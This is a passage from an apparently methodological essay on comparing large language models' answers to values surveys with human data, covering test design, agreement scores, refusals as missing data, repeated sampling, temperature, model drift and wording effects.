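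In June 2026 *The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 recent models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Every model except Talkie was in the self-expression half of the map. Talkie, which learned from texts published before 1931, was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that DeepSeek was the most secular model and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

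Neither account mentions confidence intervals, and the investor Tunguz describes the chart only as red dots for models and grey dots for countries. The standard error for Sweden is 0.05 to 0.07, so survey error could explain a model scoring 0.1 further out than the Swedish average, but could not plausibly explain one scoring half a unit further out. The error in the model's score depends on how often and in how many wordings the newspaper asked each question.

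The direction of the result has replicated better than the models' positions. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half, but they ranged from 0.88 (Gemma2-2B) to 6.05 (GPT-4o-mini) on that axis. Two small Qwen models were so secular that their points did not fit on the published chart. Part of this spread may arise because Nguyen and Ahmad used country averages to standardise the answers, which exaggerates any unusual answer.

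### Tests against a fixed country score

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the difference between models and countries. Its human data came from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that surveyed 17,370 people in 62 societies and published country scores in 2004. GLOBE has 75 items, each rated from 1 to 7, and nine dimensions, such as power distance and gender egalitarianism.

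The models answered in assigned roles, such as a middle manager in a certain kind of company, and each prompt gave one of the items. With 489 combinations of industry, company and role, each model received 36,675 different prompts, three times each, at temperature 1. Karinshak and colleagues averaged the scores of four American models and compared the result with the 2004 score for the United States, then did the same with four Chinese models and the score for China. The differences were significant in all 18 one-sample t-tests (p < 0.001).

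What counted as an observation in these tests? The published figures allow a check, because a one-sample t-test with mean $\bar m$, standard deviation $s$ and human score $h$ has

$$n = \left(\frac{t\,s}{\bar m - h}\right)^2$$

For power distance in the Chinese models, $t = 124.8$, $s = 0.801$, $\bar m = 4.699$ and $h = 3.10$, so $n$ is about 3,909, close to the 3,912 observations that eight items in 489 scenarios would give. The same calculation gives 7 to 12 items for each of the other dimensions, after rounding, and the nine counts add up to 75. Each observation was therefore one item in one scenario, averaged over the four models.

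Those 3,912 observations are far from independent. They come from eight questions and four models, and the scenarios differ only in the job described. The right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is about Chinese models in general, the four models are the sample, and their averages on power distance were 6.44, 4.21, 4.28 and 3.86. A t-test on those four numbers gives 2.7 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.07. Repeating this for every dimension leaves none of the nine Chinese comparisons significant at the 5% level, while seven of the nine American ones are. (Four models are a very small sample, and two in each group come from the same developer, so even this is generous.)

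The tests also treat the human score as an exact constant, although it is an average over a sample. GLOBE surveyed an average of about 280 people per society. If their scores on a dimension have a standard deviation of 1, the country score has a standard error of 0.06, nearly five times the 0.013 that the test uses for the models.

| Observations for the models | Human score | t for power distance, China |
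|---|---|---|
| 3,912 items in scenarios | exact | 124.8 |
| 3,912 items in scenarios | average of 280 people | 26.2 |
| 4 models | exact | 2.7 |
| 4 models | average of 280 people | 2.7 |

Leaving out the human error does not change the conclusion for a gap of 1.6 points on a seven-point scale, but it can when the gap is small. A gap of 0.1 would have a t of 7.8 if the country's published score is treated as a constant, and 1.6 if the score's error is included. Suppose that the models' true average equals the country's true average. The published score will still be off by about 0.06, and with the score treated as a constant, any gap above 0.025 counts as significant. The test's *false positive rate* would then be 68% instead of 5%. Using more scenarios would raise this rate, because it would shrink the models' standard error but not the human error.

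The comparison also has more basic problems. GLOBE covered only three major industries, so its respondents do not represent a whole country's adults. The example item describes what an organisation does ("orderliness and consistency are stressed"), and a model's guess about an imaginary company is a poor measure of values. The scores may also run in the wrong direction. In the example, 1 means strong agreement, so a low number indicates high uncertainty avoidance unless the researcher reverses it, and the paper states that the ratings needed no further steps. Reversing the American models' 2.35 on performance orientation would give 5.65, much closer to the human 6.14. However, reversing the Chinese models' score would take it further from the Chinese human score, so a scoring error can't fully explain the differences.

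Karinshak and colleagues are cautious about these ratings because with so many prompts even small differences become significant, and because GLM-4 gave high ratings on every dimension, which they attribute to its use of the scale. They prefer a second test, in which the models wrote short answers to 100 open questions per dimension and a panel of four models scored the answers. The Chinese models scored 4.70 for power distance on the ratings but 2.53 on the written answers. The human score is 3.10, so the models were significantly above it on the first test and significantly below it on the second, both with p < 0.001. A standard error over prompts doesn't account for this difference between methods.

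The open questions also produced three non-significant results, which the paper describes as alignment. One was for in-group collectivism in the Chinese models (5.095 against 5.09, p = 0.946). If the 400 answers were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 4.93 to 5.26, which is narrow enough to support equivalence within a margin of 0.2. But the panel's scores on test answers differed from human raters' scores by 0.64 on average, and collecting more answers would not reduce any part of that error that is consistently in one direction.

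### Agreement with 50,116 Europeans

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares models with individual people rather than country averages. It uses 47 questions on values and opinions from the 2023 to 2024 European Social Survey, which covers people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions include 21 items from Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and others on trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. Three of the questions have three wordings each, which brings the total to 53.

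Ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral answered every wording 20 times, in English, with no system prompt and the providers' default settings. (Mistral Medium 3.5 counts as two of the ten because it ran at two levels of reasoning effort.) The researchers kept each model's most common answer and scored its agreement with person $p$ on question $q$ as

$$A_{pmq} = 1 - \frac{|a_{pq} - a_{mq}|}{R_q}$$

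where $a_{pq}$ and $a_{mq}$ are the answers of the person and the model, and $R_q$ is the number of possible answers. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model. Wightman and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1, but as printed, the formula never reaches 0. On a five-point question the largest possible gap is four steps, which gives 0.2.

Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Their 95% intervals extend only about 0.0005 either way, because they include the sampling of people but not the variation between a model's runs. That variation was sometimes large. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in every run for 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%. (A separate joint bootstrap, which resamples both the runs and the people, gives much wider intervals.)

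Averaged over the ten models, Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, the widest gap between countries. The widest gap between groups defined by a single trait was smaller, at 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims. People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.039 higher than those who struggled most. Men and women differed by less than 0.01.

Countries also differ in who lives in them, so Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to have a similar mix of 15 traits, including education, income and religion. For Claude Opus 4.6 the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and the results for the other models were similar. The reweighting did not balance religion completely, but the small drop is good evidence that these traits are not the main reason for the differences between countries.

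They then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation between people for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. Adding the 15 traits raised the figure to between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), so more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model. On the 21 Schwartz items, country explained much less for most models, so how much nationality matters depends on whether the questions are about abstract values or about matters such as the European Union.

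An agreement score also differs from a value index because it measures how far a person's answers are from the model's but not in which direction. Two people with the same score can disagree with the model in opposite ways, and two models with the same average score can hold opposite positions.

### High scores from middle answers

The agreement score rewards a model for choosing the answer in the middle of the human distribution. As an example, suppose three invented populations answer a question with options numbered 1 to 5. In the first population, people choose all five options equally often. The second is divided, with 40% choosing 1, 10% choosing 2, nobody choosing 3, 10% choosing 4 and 40% choosing 5. The third is one-sided, with 60% choosing 1, 20% choosing 2, 10% choosing 3, 5% choosing 4 and 5% choosing 5.

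| Model's answer | Evenly spread | Divided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 3 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| always 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| drawn as people's answers are | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

In two of the three populations, a model that always picks the midpoint scores better than a model that answers exactly as people do. One of these is the divided population, where nobody chose the midpoint. The midpoint scores badly only in the population where most people agree on one end of the scale.

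The study's main text lists Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as models that tend towards the midpoint, but its appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. Whichever is right, these three models have the highest scores of the ten (0.745, 0.708 and 0.703), and some of their lead could come from noncommittal answers. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0.745 therefore does not show that it shares more values with Europeans than GPT-5.5 does.

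To check how midpoint answers affect comparisons between groups, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always answers at the midpoint. Its agreement with respondents varied between groups because some groups use the ends of the scale more than others, but the pattern could not explain the main findings. This supports their comparisons between groups. To interpret the level of the scores, a researcher would also need the midpoint model's overall average agreement and the average agreement between two randomly chosen respondents.

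### Refusals as missing data

The rate at which the ten models failed to give a usable answer ranged from 0.8% (Mistral Large) to 20.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). The survey's respondents answered 45.4 of the 47 questions on average, a non-response rate of about 3%. Wightman and colleagues dropped a wording for every model if at least one model had refused it in all 20 runs. This removed eight of the 53 wordings, mostly ones about controversial topics or particular institutions.

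| Model | No usable answer | Score on all questions it answered | Score on questions all models answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.717 | 0.708 |

Dropping the eight questions made the comparison fairer in one way, because all the models were then scored on the same questions. It also changed what the score measures. DeepSeek V4 answered all 53 questions, and its average fell from 0.632 to 0.608 when the eight were dropped, so it must have scored roughly 0.75 on those eight, much higher than on the rest. Its published score is lower because other models refused to answer some questions, and adding another model that does so could change all ten scores again.

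Answers can be missing by chance or for reasons related to what they would have been. Answers missing by chance mostly reduce precision. But if a model declines a question on homosexuality because its answer would offend someone, leaving the question out biases the result, and more runs do not remove the bias. Partial refusals raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model refuses a question 19 times and answers it once, it counts as having answered, and that one answer becomes its majority answer.

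Calculating how much the missing answers could matter is safer than guessing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no answer to seven of the 53 wordings. With all wordings weighted equally, its overall score would be 0.60 if it agreed with no one on those seven and 0.74 if it agreed perfectly with everyone. Neither extreme is possible with real people, so an analyst can narrow the range by finding the answers that agree least and most with the respondents for each unanswered wording.

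The same method works for the cultural map, where a model with one missing item would otherwise have no position. The analyst calculates the model's position with the lowest and highest possible answers to that item. If moving from 1 to 10 on the homosexuality question is a change of 2.7 standard deviations, and the item's weight in the component score is 0.25, the two positions are $1.81 \times 0.25 \times 2.7 \approx 1.2$ map units apart. With a range that wide, a model may still be clearly far from Jordan, but the analyst couldn't tell whether it is beyond Sweden.

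Researchers can also treat refusals as a result. Surveys record how often people say "don't know" or give no answer, so a researcher can compare those rates directly with the model's refusal rate. In the European data, four of the eight dropped questions were also among those that people skipped most. One of the four asked respondents to place themselves on a left-right scale, and 14.9% did not answer it.

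### Beyond every country's average

Newstream quotes *The Economist* as finding that models are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. This finding doesn't support Newstream's headline that the models' values differ fundamentally from human ones, because country averages vary far less than individuals do. If the Swedish scores are roughly symmetric, about half of all Swedes are also beyond the Swedish average.

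The number of people who score further from the mean than the most extreme country depends on how much of the variation lies between countries. Social scientists disagree about how much nations matter. In the literature that Wightman and colleagues review, Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. If 107 countries have equal populations and normally distributed scores, the highest country average will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the averages. If a share $\rho$ of the total variance lies between countries, that distance equals $2.5\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations of all individuals' scores.

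| Variance between countries | Position of the most extreme average | People further out, all countries | People further out, typical country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 0.68 | 25% | 24% |
| 15% | 0.97 | 17% | 15% |
| 27.8% | 1.32 | 9% | 6% |
| 40% | 1.58 | 6% | 2% |

The lowest and highest shares in the European study are 7.3% and 27.8%. They describe agreement with a model rather than positions on the map, and the share could be larger in a worldwide survey, which includes more varied countries. Even if the share were 40%, about one person in 18 would be further out than a model level with the most extreme country.

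Distances on the map support the same conclusion. With component scores that have a standard deviation of 1 and a quarter of the variance between countries, the typical person is about 1.9 map units from their own country's average. That distance falls from 2.0 to 1.7 as the between-country share rises from 10% to 40%. GPT-4o was closer than this to the countries it was impersonating, at 1.57 units on average. By default, it was 0.20 units from Finland, closer to that country's average than about 99% of Finns are. Distance from a country's average is therefore a poor measure of resemblance to its people.

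An extreme model is more unusual than these percentages suggest, for two reasons. First, people's scores contain error, since someone who answers carelessly or misreads a question could score very differently in a second interview. Averaging a model's score over ten prompts removes some of the comparable error. In the 27.8% row, if error makes up 40% of the variation within a typical country, the share of people whose true position is further out falls from 6% to about 2%. Second, a model may be extreme on both axes, or combine answers that people seldom combine, and then the count has to use both scores or all ten answers.

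A chart of country averages can't support the headline, however far the model is from the other points, but a single-case comparison with individual respondents in each country could, if hardly any of them had scores as extreme as the model's.

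## Experiments on repeated prompting

A single-case comparison needs a score for the model, but that score may change when the researcher sends the same prompt again. By repeating the prompt under fixed settings, the researcher can measure how much the responses vary and, from that, how precisely the runs estimate the distribution of responses for that prompt and those settings.

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the share of $n$ independent runs with that answer has a standard error of

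$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Runs | Standard error, p = 0.5 | Standard error, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.015 |

For a mean score, the standard deviation of the runs takes the place of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

### When every run gives the same answer

If all the runs agree, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the model might still sometimes give a different answer. If it did so with probability $q$, all $n$ runs would still agree with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for $q$ of about 14% after 20 identical runs and 3% after 100, or roughly $3/n$. Even if the model always gives the same answer to this prompt, the standard error doesn't include the survey's error or any effect of the wording, the order of the options or the model version.

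Models often give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models rate from 1 to 6 how strongly an American, a Mexican or a Chilean would express emotions such as pride or guilt in four situations. They ran each prompt 190 times. When the American persona had done badly in a test, every model gave the positive emotions the same rating in every run.

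To measure the spread of the ratings, the researchers converted entropy into an effective number of answers:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This measure is 6 if all six ratings are equally common and 1 if only one ever occurs. It averaged 4.94 for the American participants and 2.79 for the models playing Americans. A higher temperature made no significant difference for most models. Qwen 3's answers became more spread out at a higher temperature, but they matched fewer of the human study's findings.

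Lack of variation also breaks some standard statistics. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items varies together, has no value when nothing varies. Analysis of variance gave Bhattacharyya and colleagues very large F statistics for very small effects. They blame the near-constant answers, but the number of runs would be enough on its own. For two groups and $N$ observations,

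$$F = \frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}\,(N-2)$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance that the grouping explains. Each model produced 27,360 ratings, so a grouping that explains 1% of the variance has an F of about 276.

### How much current models vary

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and society, ten times each. Two runs of the same model chose different options 13% of the time, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The rate for runs of the same model was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 5%, and highest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 21%.

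These averages may hide large differences between questions. If a model chose at random between two equally likely answers on 26% of the questions and always gave the same answer to the rest, two runs would also differ on 13% of answers on average. Twenty runs would be more than enough for the questions with fixed answers, but would leave a standard error of 0.11 on each of the others. One such question can make a ten-item index noisy.

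The figures also overstate how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, because Lopez-Sola and colleagues reshuffled the answer options on every call. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, reversing the options changed several times as many answers as rerunning the prompt did.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studied simulated respondents instead of models' default answers. It ran the same panel of 30 simulated respondents 20 times on each model and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between respondents rather than between repeats. The correlation ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. Of the 31 models, 23 had a correlation of at least 0.78, a published figure for human respondents.

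The comparison with people favours the models, because someone who answers a survey twice may have changed their mind in between, which lowers the human figure. The coefficient also depends on how much the simulated respondents differ. If the variance is 3 between respondents and 1 between repeats, the coefficient is 0.75. If a model exaggerates the differences between respondents by doubling them, the variance between respondents rises to 12 and the coefficient rises to 0.92, even though the noise is the same. For a default model, which has no panel of respondents, the standard deviation across runs is more useful.

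Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the noise. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models perform Q-sorts ten times at each of two temperatures. In a Q-sort, a respondent ranks statements by importance or agreement. The table shows how strongly the repeats correlated.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.478 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
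| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.000 | 0.934 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was perfectly repeatable at temperature zero. Researchers who send each prompt once at that setting, assuming a second run would be identical, could therefore miss a good deal of variation.

Repeatability also doesn't indicate resemblance to people. GPT-5.1 was the least repeatable model in the study, yet at temperature zero it had the highest score for structural similarity to the human sorts, 0.372. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was almost perfectly repeatable, scored 0.065. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychological experiments. They found repeated answers so concentrated that they asked the models to state a distribution instead, as Chen and colleagues did.

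### Greedy and sampled answers

Libovický tested how far the decoding method changes a comparison with survey data. He used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all small and old by current standards, and 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. To reduce refusals, he made the questions less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". Each run put the whole questionnaire to the model in one conversation. The model gave either a number alone or its reasoning followed by a number, and Libovický compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7. These are the English results against American respondents:

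| Model and answer format | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | KL, greedy | KL, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3, reasoned | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, reasoned | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
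| EuroLLM, reasoned | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoned | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

The mean squared differences between countries, on the same questions, give a sense of scale.

| | UK | Czechia | Germany | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| UK | | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
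| Czechia | | | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Germany | | | | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| Iran | | | | | 0.030 |

With reasoning and sampling, Mistral's distance from Americans was 0.022, about the same as the distance between Czechs and Britons or Germans. With greedy decoding, the same model and prompts gave a distance of 0.188, more than twice that between Germany and Iran, the two countries furthest apart in the table. The square root of each distance gives a typical gap. On a ten-point item, this gap is about 1.3 steps with reasoning and sampling, 3.9 steps with greedy decoding, and 2.4 steps between Germany and Iran.

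Greedy decoding gave the larger squared difference in all eight rows. One reason is that it keeps only the most probable answer, while an average over sampled runs includes the others. Suppose a model answers 1 with probability 0.55 and 10 with probability 0.45, and people average 5. Greedy decoding returns 1, four points below the human average, while the sampled runs average 5.05. With reasoned answers, a greedy run is also a single long conversation, so an early answer can influence all the later ones.

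Libovický concludes that greedy decoding underestimates how well models agree with people. But averaging repeated answers lowers the measured distance even for a model that answers at random. On the four-option question used earlier to compare distance measures, random answers have a squared difference of only 0.034 and a KL divergence of about 0.15, not far from Mistral's 0.022 and 0.26. Mistral's answers correlated with one another more strongly than people's do, so they weren't simply random. Still, without a random-answer baseline, Mistral's low distances are weak evidence that it shares American values.

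KL also fell with sampling in seven of the eight rows of Libovický's table, which contradicts his statement that sampling often makes it two to three times higher. In the eighth row, where Llama 3 answered with a number only, sampling improved the squared difference but made KL much worse. Over all models, languages and countries, the two measures correlated at 0.465, or 0.717 by rank. The correlation was 0.832 for Mistral but only 0.276 for Llama 3, so a researcher's conclusion about Llama 3 could depend on which measure they report.

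### How many runs are enough

For Llama 3 against American respondents, Libovický found that the mean squared difference came within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 runs, and that KL divergence needed several hundred. The formulas for bias make this plausible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of answers is at most 0.25, so noise in the model's mean adds at most 0.0025 to the expected squared difference after 100 runs. For KL divergence on a ten-point item ($k = 10$), the approximation $(k-1)/2n$ gives a bias of 0.045 after $n = 100$ runs and 0.015 after 300. A bias of 0.045 is substantial compared with the divergence between the United States and Britain, which is only 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other.

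Most earlier studies in Libovický's list used far fewer.

| Source of the model's answers | Studies |
|---|---|
| one sampled run | 7 |
| 5 to 10 sampled runs | 3 |
| 30 sampled runs | 1 |
| 100 sampled runs | 4 |
| greedy decoding | 3 |
| answer probabilities | 5 |
| other or not stated | 2 |

Of the 15 studies that sampled complete answers, ten used ten runs or fewer. Whether that is enough depends on the statistic they computed. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and errors are independent, one run gives a standard error of 0.3 for one question, 0.095 for an average of ten and 0.025 for an average of 143. One run can therefore be adequate for a broad average but not for a short index. It is never adequate for a squared distance or a KL divergence, because averaging across questions does not remove the upward bias on each one.

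The number of runs per prompt still varies widely, from five in *Beyond Averages* to 100 in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which used Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* used ten, citing research on combining several answers into a better one, in which most gains in stability and accuracy came within the first five to ten answers. Ten runs may be enough to identify a model's most common answer, but if the model gives an answer half the time, the estimate of that frequency has a standard error of 0.16.

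Other studies look for the number of runs at which their results stabilize. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times and examined subsets of different sizes. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as theory predicts, and the study chose 50 runs because the curve seemed to flatten there. But a $1/\sqrt{n}$ curve keeps halving with every fourfold increase in $n$, so where it looks flat depends on the scale of the graph.

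Another common rule is to stop when the running average stays close to the average of all the runs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which audited its own use of this rule, points out that it can never fail, because at the last run it compares the full average with itself. It is too lenient before that as well. The average of the first $r$ of $R$ runs differs from the full average with variance

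$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

whereas its variance around the true value is $\sigma^2/r$. With 100 of 200 runs, the apparent error is about 30% smaller than the real one. Libovický's comparison with his final value has the same weakness, although it matters little if he had many more runs than the 100 he recommends.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose their 190 runs with a significance test meant to check stability, but the test can't measure it. They picked a prompt likely to produce varied answers (how strongly would someone who had done badly in a test express closeness to others?) and collected 300 answers to it from each model except Qwen. For each sample size from 10 to 200, in steps of 10, they drew two random samples from this pool, with replacement, and compared them with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than the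 other's. They repeated this 20 times per size and looked for the smallest size at which all 20 p-values were above 0.05. This was 190 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the average over models and personas.

Both samples always come from the same pool, so the null hypothesis is true at every size. A valid test at the 5% level then rejects it about 5% of the time, whether the samples contain 20 answers or 20,000. Larger samples bring the two averages closer together, but they also make the test more sensitive, and the two effects cancel. All 20 tests pass with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ at any size. (With small samples and many tied answers the test may reject less often, which makes passing easier still.)

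Applied literally, the rule would usually stop early, with a 74% chance of stopping at 30 runs or fewer and about a 1 in 3,000 chance of reaching 190. The researchers more likely wanted the tests to pass at that size and at every larger size they tried. Chance alone would then put the threshold near the top of the range, at 194 on average when some size qualifies. If they had tried sizes up to 1,000, the average would have been about 994.

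The number itself is quite reasonable. With 190 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a share near one half extends about 0.07 each way. The better method is to choose that width directly. For a half-width $h$, the number of runs is

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

At $p = 0.5$, this is about 96 runs for a half-width of 0.10, 384 for 0.05 and 2,401 for 0.02. For an index, the variance of the scores across runs replaces $p(1-p)$ and can be estimated from a few dozen trial runs. The survey's standard error limits how many runs are worth doing. Once the model's standard error is a third of the survey's, even an infinite number of further runs would narrow the interval for the gap by only about 5%.

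### Drift in hosted models

These experiments depend on the response distribution staying the same while the researcher samples it, but the distribution may change if the model runs on a provider's servers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the model behind a name, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Product drift can interrupt a study. For example, Lopez-Sola and colleagues could not run one of their safety tests on Qwen3 235B because the model was retired on 9 October 2026.

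In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured drift in five chatbot set-ups from Mistral, Google and Anthropic. Twice a day for 30 days, each one scored the long-term effects of 40 American presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5. These scores are judgements of policies rather than values, but they show how much a model's answers vary over time. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini set-ups, and 0.55 for Mistral's. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, and Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which he changed every day. Over the next 24 days the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, where it rose from 0.67 to about 1.0.

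Differences between single runs are a poor way to detect drift because they consist mostly of noise. Suppose an item's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two runs then differ by 0.34 on average. If the model's mean shifts by 0.3, an old run and a new one differ by 0.42 on average, only 0.08 more. Yet a researcher who averaged 100 runs from a single day would report a standard error of 0.03, a tenth of the shift.

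Vasilyev also identified three sudden changes that left little or no trace in the chat interface. Claude Sonnet 5 gave different answers on the days when it reported a later knowledge cutoff. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, when its chat system changed. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. The experiment used consumer chat services, where web search and hidden settings can also change the answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev, it also found both gradual drift and abrupt changes, some of them unexplained.

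Requesting a fixed version through a programming interface is safer but doesn't guarantee consistent behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from June and August under one fixed checkpoint. One component of the model's bias had halved, while a related one hadn't changed. The model had used extended reasoning in 59% of the June runs but in all runs with the configuration the study later recovered. A single summary score can hide such a change, and so can a value index if one item rises while another falls.

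To detect drift, researchers can spread the runs over several weeks, since more runs on the same day don't help. They can record the date of each run and keep the item-level answers. If they also repeat a few fixed questions in every session, with identical wording and option order, they can check directly whether the model has changed.

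## Experiments on question wording, and tests that allow for it

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show how its answers would change if the question were reworded, and even a trivial rewording can change them a lot. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, about Ronald Fisher. It answered yes 87.0% of the time to "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and 94.8% of the time to "R.A. Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?"

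With 168,700 answers to each prompt, a standard test gave a p-value of practically zero. The gap was about 80 standard errors, but with 20 answers to each prompt the same gap would be about 0.9 standard errors, too small to notice. The result is correct, because the two prompts do have different response distributions. But a researcher who wants the model's opinion of Fisher has no reason to prefer either prompt. If 90% of some population called him great, the model would be significantly below that figure on one wording and significantly above it on the other.

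### A test against a set of wordings

Acharyya and colleagues replace the single comparison prompt with a set of prompts that the researcher considers equivalent. The null hypothesis is that the tested prompt's yes rate lies within the range of rates that this set produces. The researcher draws $m$ wordings from the set, runs each one $r$ times, and finds the smallest gap between the tested prompt's rate $\hat{p}'$ and any of theirs:

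$$T = \min_{j} |\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'|$$

The test reports a difference only if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. To choose the threshold, assume that the wordings' true rates are spread evenly between $a$ and $b$. The worst case under the null hypothesis is a tested prompt at the very edge of this range. A randomly drawn wording then falls within $\varepsilon$ of it with probability $\varepsilon/(b-a)$, so all $m$ wordings miss it with probability

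$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{b-a}\right)^m$$

The number of wordings must be large enough to keep this below the false positive rate $\alpha$. If the range is 0.20 wide and the threshold is 0.05, a test with $\alpha = 5\%$ needs 11 wordings.

This calculation treats the rates as known. Estimating them well enough takes a great many runs, because the bound in the paper's theorem adds $2m/\sqrt{r}$ to the false positive rate for $m$ wordings with $r$ runs each. In one of the paper's examples, with 26 wordings and 192,307 runs of each, that term is 0.12, which exceeds Acharyya and colleagues' 10% target. The bound is conservative, and their simulated error rates were lower. The whole experiment used about 24 million answers to variants of one yes-or-no question and cost around $200.

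The test worked as intended. It rarely reported a difference when only the dots in "R.A." changed, readily detected one when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician", and detected the smaller effect of "geneticist" given enough runs. But the result depends on which wordings are counted as equivalent. The set used here included "biostatistician", which another researcher might have left out.

In a survey comparison, the human share can replace the tested prompt. The null hypothesis is then that at least one acceptable wording would make the model answer as the population does. This standard is lenient, because a model whose yes rate runs from 0.3 to 0.9 across wordings would match any population whose yes rate falls in that range. Rejecting the hypothesis is therefore strong evidence of a difference, but failing to reject it shows very little.

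### Why more runs can mislead

Most researchers want to compare averages, and for that they need the error in a model's average over several wordings. Suppose that run $k$ under wording $j$ gives the score

$$y_{jk} = \mu + u_j + e_{jk}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average over all equivalent wordings, $u_j$ is the shift that wording $j$ causes, and $e_{jk}$ is the noise of a single run. Let the shifts have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, all independent. The average over $M$ wordings with $R$ runs each contains $M$ shifts, each with a weight of $1/M$, and $MR$ noise terms, each with a weight of $1/MR$. Squaring the weights and adding up gives

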